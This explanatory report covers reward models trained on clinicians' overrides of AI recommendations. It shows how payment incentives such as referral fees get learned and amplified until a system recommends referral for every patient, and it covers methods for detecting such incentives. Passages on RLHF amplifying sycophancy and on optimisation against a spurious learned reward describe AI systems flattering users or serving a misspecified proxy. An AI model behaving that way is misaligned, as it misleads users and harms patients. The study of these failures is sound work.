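# Reward models that learn institutional incentives from expert overrides

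## Overrides, reward models and practice patterns

Many AI systems make recommendations to an expert, such as a doctor, loan officer or social worker, who makes the final decision. In an override, also called a correction, the expert rejects or changes the recommendation. Overrides are routine in medicine. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

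Researchers have mostly taken such figures as a sign of poor alerts or tired staff, but Singh and colleagues see the overrides as training data. An override shows what an expert preferred to the system's suggestion in a real case. A developer can use many overrides to train a reward model, which scores actions or answers, and then optimise another system to get high scores from it. If the experts have knowledge that the system lacks, its next recommendations should improve.

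An institutional incentive is any reward, penalty or constraint that an institution attaches to an expert's choice, including pay, liability, workload and custom. If these incentives influenced the overrides, the reward model learns them along with the expertise, and a system optimised against that model reproduces both.

### From choices to scores

The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair, a record that someone chose one option over another in a given case. Developers of language models collect these pairs in bulk by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. To turn pairs into scores they usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If R(a) and R(b) are the scores of options a and b, the probability that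 a person chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the further a's score is above b's, the closer the probability is to 1.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. Suppose 100 clinicians face the same case, and 80 refer the patient to a specialist while 20 start a drug themselves. The developer wants the scores that make those 100 choices most probable. Any two scores will do if referral scores higher by ln(80/20), about 1.39, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39)) is 0.8, the share who chose referral.

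A training algorithm reaches that gap in small steps. Each pair raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. At the start, the scores are equal and every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the 80 referrals outweigh the 20 drug starts by 40 to 10. Once the gap reaches 1.39, each referral has a weight of only 0.2 and each drug start 0.8. Both sides then total 16, and the scores stop changing.

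Only the gap between the two scores affects the probabilities, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The gap depends only on how often these clinicians referred patients. It would be 1.39 whether they referred because patients do better with a specialist, because the clinic earns more that way, or because nobody there had ever started a patient on the drug.

A working reward model takes a description of the case as input so that it can learn from cases that are similar but not identical. Singh and colleagues make the score depend on the patient's state and on the context, meaning the payment contract, rules and resources under which an expert decides. The same action can therefore score differently under different contracts. They also give more weight to pairs from more skilled clinicians. In their design, the recommending system scores every candidate action and shows the clinician the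 highest-scoring one.

### Accepting, modifying and rejecting

A rejection yields a complete preference pair if the record includes what the clinician did instead. The clinician's action is recorded as preferred over the recommendation. This has one advantage over the usual feedback on language models, where both answers come from the model, because a clinician can choose something the system would never have proposed. If the software stores only a click on "reject", the developer must search the patient's later record for what the clinician did.

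In a modification, the clinician changes part of the recommendation, for example by keeping the drug but halving the dose. This also gives a pair, and the change shows that the recommendation was nearly right and in which direction it was wrong. Singh and colleagues rate modification the most informative of the three responses. Their reasoning works when the distance between two actions is measurable, as with doses or the date of a repeat blood test. It is much less clear what the distance would be between starting a drug and referring a patient.

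Developers learn least from acceptances. When a clinician does what the system proposed, the record contains no alternative, so the developer has to assume what the clinician would have done without advice. The clinician may also have accepted the advice without weighing it. Singh and colleagues imagine an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of the recommendations she sees, so her acceptances contain almost no information even though they look like agreement.

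All three responses are attractive as data because they come from real work. The person choosing is trained for the job, the choice has consequences, and the developer can often find out later what happened to the patient. Real work also exposes the person to the employer's incentives. Their choice can lose a billable visit, which is not a risk for someone comparing two chatbot answers on a screen.

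### A heart-failure patient and a referral

The central case in Singh and colleagues is a 67-year-old with Stage C heart failure, meaning structural heart damage and a history of symptoms. The AI system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug originally developed to lower blood glucose that guidelines now recommend for heart failure. The primary-care clinician managing the patient overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to cardiology. This becomes one preference pair in the data, with referral preferred over starting the drug.

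Singh and colleagues put the benefit of the recommendation at about 26% fewer hospitalisations for heart failure, which is roughly right but does not match the hospitalisation results of the two trials they cite. In DAPA-HF, 4,744 patients with a weakly pumping heart received either the SGLT2 inhibitor dapagliflozin or a placebo and were followed for a median of 18.2 months. The 26% reduction in that trial applies to a combined endpoint, which *SGLT2 Inhibitors vs. GLP-1 Agonists* defines as cardiovascular death or worsening heart failure. For hospitalisation alone, the review *SGLT2 Inhibitors* gives a hazard ratio of 0.70, meaning that the rate of hospitalisation for heart failure was 30% lower on the drug than on placebo. EMPEROR-Reduced, which tested empagliflozin in 3,730 similar patients, had almost the same results, with hazard ratios of 0.75 for its combined endpoint and 0.70 for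 hospitalisation.

Pooled trials do show a 26% fall in hospitalisations. *Lessons from a pre-specified meta-analysis of sodium-glucose cotransporter-2 (SGLT2) inhibitors* reports a hazard ratio of 0.74 for a first heart-failure hospitalisation among 12,251 patients in two trials, DELIVER and EMPEROR-Preserved. Their hearts pumped normally or only slightly weakly. A wider pooled analysis, *Glucose cotransporter-2 inhibitors on mortality and hospitalization in heart failure patients*, also reports 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.81. The reduction is between a quarter and a third, depending on the kind of heart failure.

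These trials compared a drug with a placebo, so they don't show how starting the drug in primary care compares with referring the patient to someone who may start it. There is strong evidence that the patient should get the drug, but the harm from a referral depends on the wait. A patient who sees a cardiologist next week and leaves with a prescription has lost very little. Singh and colleagues count the delay against the referral but report no figures for its length.

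### How payment can favour the referral

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each visit, test or procedure. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, describes traditional fee-for-service as payment for specific activities or devices. Singh and colleagues argue that the referral is economically rational under such a contract because it produces further billable visits, it spares the primary-care clinician a perceived liability, and nobody faces a penalty while the patient waits.

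*Are We Over-Testing?* describes a long-standing view that doctors gain privately from doing more, through extra revenue or protection from risk, and so on average do more than they should. Economists usually call this moral hazard. In this referral, the money for the cardiology visit goes to whoever employs the cardiologist, so a hospital group that owns both clinics gains revenue. An independent family practice doesn't, but it gains protection from blame and a shorter appointment, which may be reason enough to refer.

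Outcome-based payment depends on what happens to the patient. Singh and colleagues' clearest current example is ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year Medicare programme with a start date of 5 July 2026. Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, an organisation receives a fixed amount per patient per year, and CMS withholds half of it until the year is over. Each patient has targets, such as a systolic blood pressure below 130 or at least 10 points lower than at the start. In the first year, the organisation earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If only 40% do, it earns 40/50, or 80%, and the cut for missed targets cannot exceed half. The organisation earns nothing for an extra visit and can lose money if a delay leaves patients short of their targets.

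The heart-failure case does not fit ACCESS well. Heart failure does not qualify a patient for the programme, and CMS excludes people with severe heart failure from the two tracks for heart, kidney and metabolic disease. Someone with milder heart failure could enter because of diabetes, for instance, but the payment would then depend on blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and blood glucose, not on hospitalisation for heart failure or how soon the patient got an SGLT2 inhibitor. The economics would reverse as Singh and colleagues describe only if the contract paid for heart-failure outcomes.

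Payment affects clinicians' decisions slowly, through the organisation, rather than through a fee calculation before each one. Singh and colleagues say that a clinician who sees two such patients in a row, one under each kind of contract, will almost certainly treat them identically. But a clinic paid mainly through outcome-based contracts has reason to set up dosing protocols, follow-up blood tests and pharmacist support, and its clinicians get used to starting the drug. A fee-for-service clinic typically has none of this, so it refers patients, and a clinician who trains there may never have to start the drug alone.

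The result is a practice pattern, a regular way of handling similar cases that people share within an institution or region. They can follow it in good faith. If asked why the patient went to cardiology, the clinician may sincerely answer that heart failure belongs with cardiologists, and believe that this is a medical opinion. This makes a practice pattern much harder to find in override data than a bribe or a billing rule.

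### Where the problem was first stated

The underlying worry predates reward models trained on overrides. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) pointed out that health data measure both the inputs to a prediction and its target imperfectly. They argued that an algorithm trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment.

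Singh and colleagues raised the problem for overrides in April 2026. Their conceptual paper provides definitions, formulas and a blueprint for a system. It grew out of work on a single live deployment under outcome-based contracts, but it reports no validation results. They say validation is under way and will be published separately. The rates at which different groups of clinicians override the paper's heart-failure recommendation are illustrations, not findings.

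The authors also have a commercial interest in their conclusion. The paper comes from Altitude, a venture-backed company that sells a platform for improving clinicians' performance and names Singh and Gupta as the leaders of its team. In April 2026 CMS (2026) listed Altitude Cares Inc among the organisations accepted for ACCESS, but noted that acceptance did not guarantee participation. Preqin's *Altitude Cares Inc*, an entry in an investor database, links that name to the web domain in the paper's contact address. The paper urges policymakers to expand payment schemes like ACCESS, and it claims that a company which captures overrides from its first day gains a compounding advantage over later entrants. It gives the company's name under the title but has no statement of interests.

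Under the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, a model fitted to choices reproduces whatever drove those choices, so accepting the basic mechanism doesn't require trusting the company. The further claim that overrides made under outcome-based contracts are better training data is empirical, and the paper has no measurements to support it.

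## What the model learns when experts answer to their institution

A simple model of choice shows what happens to the heart-failure referral. Suppose that a clinician who sees a patient in state s gives each possible action a the total

U(s,a) = V(s,a) + λb(a) + noise

V is the action's value to the patient. The bonus b is any benefit the institution attaches to the action, such as money, protection from blame or a shorter appointment. The weight λ measures how strongly the bonus influences this clinician, and it is 0 for a clinician the institution doesn't influence. The noise is everything that varies from day to day. The clinician takes the action with the highest total.

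Economists usually assume that the noise on each action is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. The difference between two such terms follows the logistic curve, so the probability of choosing a over another action a′ is

P(a over a′) = σ([V(s,a) − V(s,a′)] + λ[b(a) − b(a′)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with V + λb in place of the score, so a model fitted to the choices learns the sum. As in the example with 80 referrals and 20 drug starts, training stops when the predicted probability equals p, the share of clinicians who chose a. As choices accumulate, p approaches the probability above, so the gap between the fitted scores approaches the difference in V plus λ times the difference in b.

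In an invented example, the drug is worth 1 more to the patient than the referral, the bonus favours referral by 1.5, and λ is 1. Without the bonus, clinicians would start the drug in σ(1), or 73%, of cases. With it, the fitted gap between drug and referral is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and clinicians refer in σ(0.5), or 62%, of cases.

More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to V. The standard error of the gap is 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n choices, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.90 to −0.10 with 100 choices and from −0.54 to −0.46 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true difference for the patient, which is +1. Testing the model on new cases from the same clinics won't reveal the error, because those clinicians have the same bonus and the model predicts their choices well.

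### From 62% to 100%

A system that always shows the highest-scoring action recommends referral for every such patient. The clinicians had started the drug in 38% of cases, so their patients gained 0.38 on average compared with referring everybody. If clinicians follow the system, that gain falls to zero. The system does worse than the clinicians it learned from because it removes the day-to-day variation in their decisions that sometimes benefited patients.

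Developers of language models often optimise less aggressively by adding a penalty of strength β that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The odds of one answer over another are then the starting odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). If the starting odds are even and the reward gap is 0.5, the favoured answer appears 62% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.25 and over 99% at β = 0.1.

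*BA-DPO* (2026) shows formally that annotators' votes determine how their biases differ from one another, but not the size of a bias c that they all share. Moving c into the reward leaves every predicted vote unchanged, but it multiplies the trained model's odds of giving an answer with the favoured attribute by e^(c/β). With c = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by more than three million.

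Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, points to the same origin. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create it, so the source must be the learned reward, which reflects what raters preferred. The paper adds that a few answers with unusually high scores can reverse the direction of the effect under strong optimisation, though such outliers can't occur in a choice between two actions.

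*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a theoretical counterpart to the fall from 0.38 to zero. It splits a learned reward into a true and a spurious part, much as V + λb does. In its example with two possible outputs, optimising the learned reward lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in training.

### When the incentive carries over

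Many institutional incentives don't affect the model's recommendations. The model inherits a harmful incentive only if that incentive favors some options over others, outweighs the patient's interest, applies to most of the experts in the record, and stays the same throughout the record. The model must also be trained without data on outcomes.

Suppose the clinic earns the 1.5 bonus whichever action the clinician takes. Only gaps between scores matter, so the bonus cancels. The fitted gap is then the patient's +1, and the system recommends the drug. Even a very large payment is harmless if it doesn't depend on the decision. But equal fees don't guarantee equal bonuses, because under a flat fee per patient, a referral that ends the appointment early still has an advantage.

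If the bonus favours referral by only 0.5, the fitted gap is +0.5. Clinicians start the drug in 62% of cases and the system recommends it in all of them, so this time optimisation helps the patients, as developers hope it will when they learn from imperfect experts. In a real record, however, patients benefit by different amounts. A bonus of 1.5 makes the model rank referral above the drug for every patient who would gain less than 1.5 from the drug, so the errors fall on patients with a small or moderate benefit. Even when the model ranks the options correctly, the size of the gap is wrong. This matters when a clinic compares gaps that carry different bonuses, for instance to decide whether a pharmacist should spend an hour on one patient's heart drug or another's insulin.

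The result also depends on the share of experts who have the incentive. If half the choices come from clinicians with no bonus, who refer 27% of the time, the overall referral rate is 45% and the fitted gap is 0.22 in favour of the drug. In this example the order reverses only when about 65% of the choices come from clinicians with the bonus. A score fitted to the pooled choices describes neither group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that the standard formula assumes all annotators share a single preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal the hidden types in a mixed group; identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. A developer who knows where each clinician works can fit the groups separately.

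Variation over time can help too. Suppose the clinic changes its contract in July and the bonus disappears. Referrals of similar patients drop from 62% to 27%, which corresponds to a change of 1.5 in the gap. If nothing else changed in July, a developer who knows the date can attribute that change to the contract and rank the actions without its effect. Comparing sites with different bonuses works the same way. If the bonus never varies, data from more clinics does not help to isolate its effect.

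Outcomes are the remaining safeguard. If the developer links the choices to later hospital admissions and the referred patients do worse, training can push the gap back above zero. Singh and colleagues deliberately keep outcomes out of their training formula and use them to check the finished model. If its preferred actions go with worse outcomes in held-out cases, they reject it and restart training with stronger assumptions about each clinician's skill. That check could well catch the referral model. But the restart only changes how much weight each clinician gets, so if the skilled ones have the same bonus as everyone else, the new fit returns to −0.5.

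### Why choices alone can't separate value from bonus

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong negative result about it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

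A clinician who refers every heart-failure patient might value referrals and pursue them efficiently. She might also have no goal and refer out of habit, or she could hate referrals but always fail to avoid them. A sensible observer would suggest that she wants her patients to do well but that her clinic's rules distort her decisions. All four explanations fit every choice she makes. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

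The usual scientific response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or how they fall short of getting it, that can't be learned from observation.

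V + λb allows far fewer explanations than an arbitrary planner, but several can still fit the same behaviour. If a drug is worth 1 more than referral and the bonus for referring is 1.5, the referral rate is 62%. The rate is the same if the drug is worth 3 more and the bonus is 3.5, or if referral is worth 0.5 more to the patient and there is no bonus. Clinicians in a fee-for-service practice might sincerely offer that last explanation. However, the theorem covers only behaviour, and a developer also has clinical trials and fee schedules. The theorem is a reason to use that evidence alongside overrides rather than give up on them.

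Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong an algorithm's assumptions about a person can be before the reward it learns becomes misleading. They compared the process that generates the person's choices with the one the algorithm assumes, given infinite data. One common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often. For a single choice between two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Skalse and Abate proved that an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to find the best action only if people take that action more often than any other. Clinicians who refer 62% of the time when the drug is better fail this condition, while those with the smaller bonus of 0.5 meet it.

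A guarantee for the whole ranking requires much more. It tolerates only a wrong noise level, meaning a wrong estimate of how consistently people choose. A bonus is a different kind of mistake, so a score can put the right action first and still misorder the others. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better ones reduced them. A developer may therefore benefit from removing even part of the bonus.

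*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumption about how a person behaves is false, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own. The developer therefore can't detect the false assumption from the fitted reward alone. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, points out that a reward fitted without data on a relevant circumstance can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, if the data leave out bus timetables, driving may get a high score among people who have no bus. Referrals could be misread in the same way if the records omit whether a clinic has a pharmacist.

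When decisions unfold over time, the reward is ambiguous in a further way, even if the behavioural assumption is right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. That term doesn't change the best course of action as long as the surroundings stay the same. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper shows that if the surroundings change, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward still leads to the best actions. For example, a score learned where cardiologists see patients within two weeks may not lead to the best actions where the wait is six months.

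Experts' incentives can also make them look less well informed than they are. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) studied more than a million records from free pre-pregnancy check-ups in Henan Province, China, in which doctors had classified pregnancies as high or low risk. Researchers often compare doctors with an algorithm by plotting the share of true problems caught against the share of false alarms. Feng and colleagues show that the doctors' average can lie below the algorithm's curve even when the algorithm is no better informed than they are, contrary to what researchers often conclude. Suppose a cautious doctor catches 60% of problems with 36% false alarms, and a less cautious one catches 20% with 4%. Both could lie exactly on the curve, but their average is 40% caught with 20% false alarms, and the curve might allow 45% at that rate. The gap comes entirely from how differently the two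 doctors weigh missed problems against false alarms. A developer who grades clinicians' skill this way may mark them down for their incentives.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) first considers whether a model of someone's bias can be identified from behaviour at all, before any attempt to correct for it. An intervention can supply information that observation lacks, and the simplest intervention is to ask the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The cup stays upright but passes the laptop at varying distances, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup. With their method, the robot looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, tells the person which of them are unclear and requests new demonstrations.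 In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward better than asking random questions or simply collecting more demonstrations.

### Choices that people would take back

Asking works for the coffee cup because the person knows the answer. Psychologists have studied many other cases in which people's behaviour differs from what they would want on reflection. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and buys small bags to limit how much they eat. The pantry records how quickly the bags run out and replaces them with large ones. It has correctly predicted what the owner will eat but failed to learn what the owner prefers, which was its job.

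Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the developer must work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind that the data don't contain. The problem also arises with experts' behaviour. The paper cites research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and an algorithm trained on their readings learns from the tired readings along with the rest. As with the bonus, more data improves the prediction of behaviour but doesn't bring the developer closer to the goal.

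Kleinberg and colleagues also describe evidence from a deployed system, Facebook. In an audit, its news feed ranked posts by friends from another ethnic group lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no such pattern, and people deliberate more when choosing friends. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to automatic behaviour, and a laboratory experiment in which time pressure increased the bias supports this explanation.

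Institutional incentives differ from fatigue and temptation because the expert may stand by the choice. A tired radiologist who misses a fracture will change her reading when she is shown it the next morning, but a clinician who reviews last month's referral on a quiet afternoon may well refer the patient again because he regards the referral as good medicine. The remedies in *The Inversion Problem*, such as giving more weight to deliberate behaviour or surveying people about what they really want, would then still favour the referral. They should work better where clinicians are aware of the pressure, for example if they would privately admit to referring because the clinic expects it.

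The two problems also differ in whom the system is meant to serve. The pantry is meant to serve the person whose behaviour it observes, so recovering that person's considered preferences would solve the problem. A clinical system observes the clinician but is meant to serve the patient. Even perfect knowledge of the clinician's considered preferences might not be enough, because those preferences could include avoiding lawsuits or keeping the clinic solvent.

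### Scoring an action by its contract

Singh and colleagues account for payment incentives by making their reward R(s,a,c) depend on the context c, which includes the contract. In the running example, the model would learn a gap of −0.5 under fee-for-service and +1 under the outcome-based contract, assuming the latter carries no bonus either way. Both predictions are correct, and a single pooled score would have gotten at least one of them wrong.

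The model treats referral as the right action wherever referral makes the institution money. Because the system shows the highest-scoring action, it recommends the drug for one patient and a referral for another with the same heart condition, solely because of who pays.

Singh and colleagues accept this when they write that the right action "incorporates both clinical value and economic context". Elsewhere they say the model should learn that starting the drug in primary care is the clinically correct action for the patient's state. A change of payer can't make an action incorrect if it is correct for the patient's state, so the formula fits the first statement but contradicts the second.

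Part of the conflict comes from putting too much into the context. If a clinic has nobody to check a patient's kidney function after the drug is started, referral may be better for the patient. The lack of staff is a fact about resources and belongs in V, while the fee for the cardiology visit belongs in b. A developer could record the two separately, fit both and rank actions on V alone. This is difficult because resources and payment incentives tend to go together, since clinics with outcome-based contracts are also the ones that have built dosing protocols and follow-up.

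Scoring every patient as if an outcome-based contract applied doesn't help either, because such a contract also carries a bonus for whatever it measures. Singh and colleagues themselves imagine an organisation under value-based payment whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiology.

Conditioning on the contract can also fail to detect the incentive. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the context is effectively constant within a single organisation, which leaves the model nothing to compare. They also say that clinicians at a clinic with patients under both contracts will treat the two groups alike, so the model would learn that the contract makes no difference and give both groups the gap of −0.5.

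The paper also divides a clinician's capability into the skill to carry out an action and "alignment", which measures whether the clinician's habits serve patients' outcomes or fee-for-service incentives. This might help, because a model could then give less weight to skilled clinicians with poor alignment. But the training formula uses a single number for capability, and the authors leave the two-part version to future work. For now, the contract-conditioned score is better suited to forecasting how many referrals a clinic will make than to deciding which patients to refer.

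### Institutional reasons that belong in the reward

Some of what an institution asks of its staff is legitimate. Suppose a cardiology department has ten open appointments a week. For one patient with mild heart failure, referral is worth 0.3 more than the drug, but the appointment would be worth 0.8 to a sicker patient on the waiting list. Counting both patients, the drug is better by 0.5. A clinician who declines to refer because appointments are limited is right to do so. A model that removes every institutional influence would also remove this legitimate response to limited appointments.

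The problem here is that V is defined to cover only the patient being seen. The developer can subtract the harm to other patients as a separate term, and update that term when the department hires another cardiologist. If the model has to learn about the cardiologist shortage from overrides, it will keep discouraging referrals after the shortage ends.

The system should enforce legal duties separately from the learned score, where a prohibition becomes a penalty that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh. If a nurse has no authority to prescribe a drug, for example, the system should remove that action from the list before it scores anything.

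Singh and colleagues' classification of overrides helps somewhat. They discard overrides caused by a lack of time or staff and record those that follow an institutional protocol as context. In one of their examples, a clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off on heart-failure drugs. The clinic may have introduced the rule after a patient came to harm, or because the rule brings in consultations. The context field would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out why the rule exists.

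Revenue is hard to dismiss, because a clinic that loses money on every patient will eventually close. But λ measures how much revenue has influenced clinicians in the past, and nobody decided that revenue should count for that much. If a hospital's board wants revenue to influence recommendations, it can add revenue as a separate term with a published weight, which patients and regulators can challenge. Kleinberg and colleagues make the related point that engineers have standard tools for balancing several goals, but those tools can't help if the data don't measure the goals that matter.

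Liability is the most awkward case because a clinician's fear of being sued partly reflects real danger to the patient and partly reflects self-protection, and both lead to the same referral. A rough test is whether the clinic would be willing to tell the patient its reason. It could easily explain that it can't provide the monitoring a drug needs, but would find it much harder to say that it is referring them to shift the blame to someone else.

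## Testing whether a record carries institutional incentives

A developer can check a record of overrides for institutional incentives before training on it. The best methods come from health economics, where researchers have long tried to explain why similar patients get different care in different places. In 2012, for example, Medicare spent $13,596 per person in the Miami region and $7,998 in the Minneapolis region, after adjustment for age, race, sex and prices.

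### Cardiologists who move

If local conditions influence treatment, doctors who move should start to treat patients differently. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, tested this on 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients for heart attacks between 1998 and 2012, 3,089 of whom moved to another hospital region. He examined only whether the patient had a cardiac catheterisation within two days of admission. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage. The more conservative approach is to start with drugs and wait. The share of patients who had the early procedure was below 41% in the lowest fifth of regions and above 53% in the highest.

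When a cardiologist moves from a region with a 40% rate to one with a 50% rate, Molitor estimates that her own rate rises by 6.3 points. It would stay the same if her habits were fixed and rise by 10 points if it depended only on place. For the same difference between hospitals, the estimated rise is 8 points. The whole change came within the first year.

Molitor found no sign that cardiologists who already favoured catheterisation chose to move to regions that do more of it. Before they moved, those bound for high-rate regions practised much like colleagues from the same region who were bound for low-rate ones. He also checked whether the new hospital's equipment or other specialists, rather than the cardiologist's own judgement, had changed the patients' treatment. The estimate hardly changed when he looked only at hospitals with catheterisation facilities, or only at patients who arrived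 when a single cardiologist was admitting.

All of these patients had traditional fee-for-service Medicare, so no one moved from fee-for-service to outcome-based payment. Local pay arrangements may explain part of the change, for instance if one hospital rewards its cardiologists for procedures and another doesn't. Malpractice law, colleagues or the skill of the nursing staff may also explain part of it. The study is strong evidence that place affects expert decisions, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from pay.

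### How much belongs to the doctor

Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measured all the care that a sample of traditional Medicare patients received between 1998 and 2013, adjusted for local prices. About 650,000 of the patients and 75,000 of the physicians moved between regions, which allowed the researchers to separate the influence of patients, physicians and the practice environment (such as hospital capacity, ownership and organisational culture). Patients' health and preferences accounted for 46% of the difference in care between regions above and below the median, physicians for 35%, the environment for only 13%, and how patients and physicians were matched for the remaining 6%.

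The two studies define the environment differently. Molitor counts everything that stays behind when a cardiologist moves, including the patients, while Badinski and colleagues count patients separately. A fairer comparison is how far the care a physician gives each patient shifts toward the new region's average after the physician moves, which is 40% to 50% of the way in Badinski and colleagues' data and 63% to 80% in Molitor's.

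Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of specialty. When Badinski and colleagues looked at cardiology alone, physicians explained 3% of the regional difference and the environment 82%. In primary care the shares were 19% and 26%. Badinski and colleagues suggest this is because cardiologists depend more on equipment such as catheterisation laboratories. That can't be the whole explanation, because Molitor's estimate held up in hospitals that had a catheterisation laboratory.

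Referrals are especially hard to attribute to either the doctor or the place. A physician's referrals lead to appointments with other physicians, but the main analysis by Badinski and colleagues attributes differences in the number of physicians a patient sees to the environment or to patient demand. Attributing the whole environmental part to physicians instead would raise their share of the regional difference from 35% to 68%. Neither figure is therefore a reliable estimate of how much the institution matters in a record that consists mostly of referral decisions.

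For *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues gave physicians written cases and asked what they would recommend. They concluded that beliefs about treatment are a key correlate of regional spending. Badinski and colleagues compared their own estimates with these answers and found that in regions where the share of primary-care physicians who favoured aggressive end-of-life care was one standard deviation higher, patients received about 7.5% more care per physician they saw.

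But physicians may hold these beliefs because of where they have worked. In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) followed 2,714 internists who took their certification exam in 2002, moved to a new region after training, and took another exam about ten years later. They picked out questions on which the most conservative treatment was the correct answer. Among internists with the same initial score, those in the regions with the most intensive care later scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on these questions than those in the least intensive regions.

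The difference is small, about 3% of the conservative questions by the paper's conversion, or half a question on a typical exam with 16 of them. The internists also chose where to move, so their destinations may reflect differences that the first exam didn't measure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the physician's share of variation is free of institutional influence, since a clinician can learn a habit under one contract and take it to the next job.

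Other researchers follow the same patients from one doctor to another. *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care* studies Medicare patients whose primary-care physician retired or relocated. Their care shifted towards the new physician's style and stayed there for several years. However, patients who change doctors usually change practices too. In *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, patients more often ended up in group practices, and the doctors who took them on had 7.4% more patients than before. If a patient gets fewer tests after such a switch, the new doctor may be more cautious or just busier.

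### Before and after a payment change

Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied how fees affect the care physicians provide. In 1997 Medicare merged many of the regions it used to set physicians' fees, so fees rose in some areas and fell in others for administrative reasons. On average, a 2% rise in fees led to a 3% rise in the amount of care. The response was larger for elective procedures than for those that leave the physician less choice.

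A developer can look for a similar break in an override record. The developer needs the date of the payment change, similar cases from before and after it, and a comparison group whose payment stayed the same. In the earlier example, a clinic's referral rate fell from 62% to 27% when its contract changed in July. Suppose that over the same months, the rate at a clinic whose contract didn't change fell from 60% to 50%, perhaps because of a new guideline.

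The score gap fell by 1.5 at the first clinic and 0.4 at the second, so the estimated effect of the contract is 1.1. With 100 cases per clinic in each period, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.9. The uncertainty is greater than this if a few clinicians made most of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

This calculation assumes that the two clinics' rates would have changed by the same amount without the new contract. The developer should plot monthly rates before July and distrust the estimate if their rates were already diverging. A sudden change in July that affects only the actions the contract rewards or penalises would point to an incentive. If prescriptions for unrelated conditions changed just as much, something other than the contract probably caused the change.

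Other changes often coincide with a new contract. A clinic that signs an outcome-based contract may hire a pharmacist in the same month, which makes it safer to start drugs in primary care. The contract may also bring in healthier patients. Software updates are easy to overlook. If an update that month made the system recommend referral more often, clinicians might override it less often while treating every patient as before. Comparing what clinicians did is therefore better than comparing how often they disagreed with the system.

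A record that shows no break may still carry institutional incentives. Clinicians may have changed their behaviour months earlier, when management announced the contract, or they may keep referring out of habit long after the fee has ended.

### Experts who change sites

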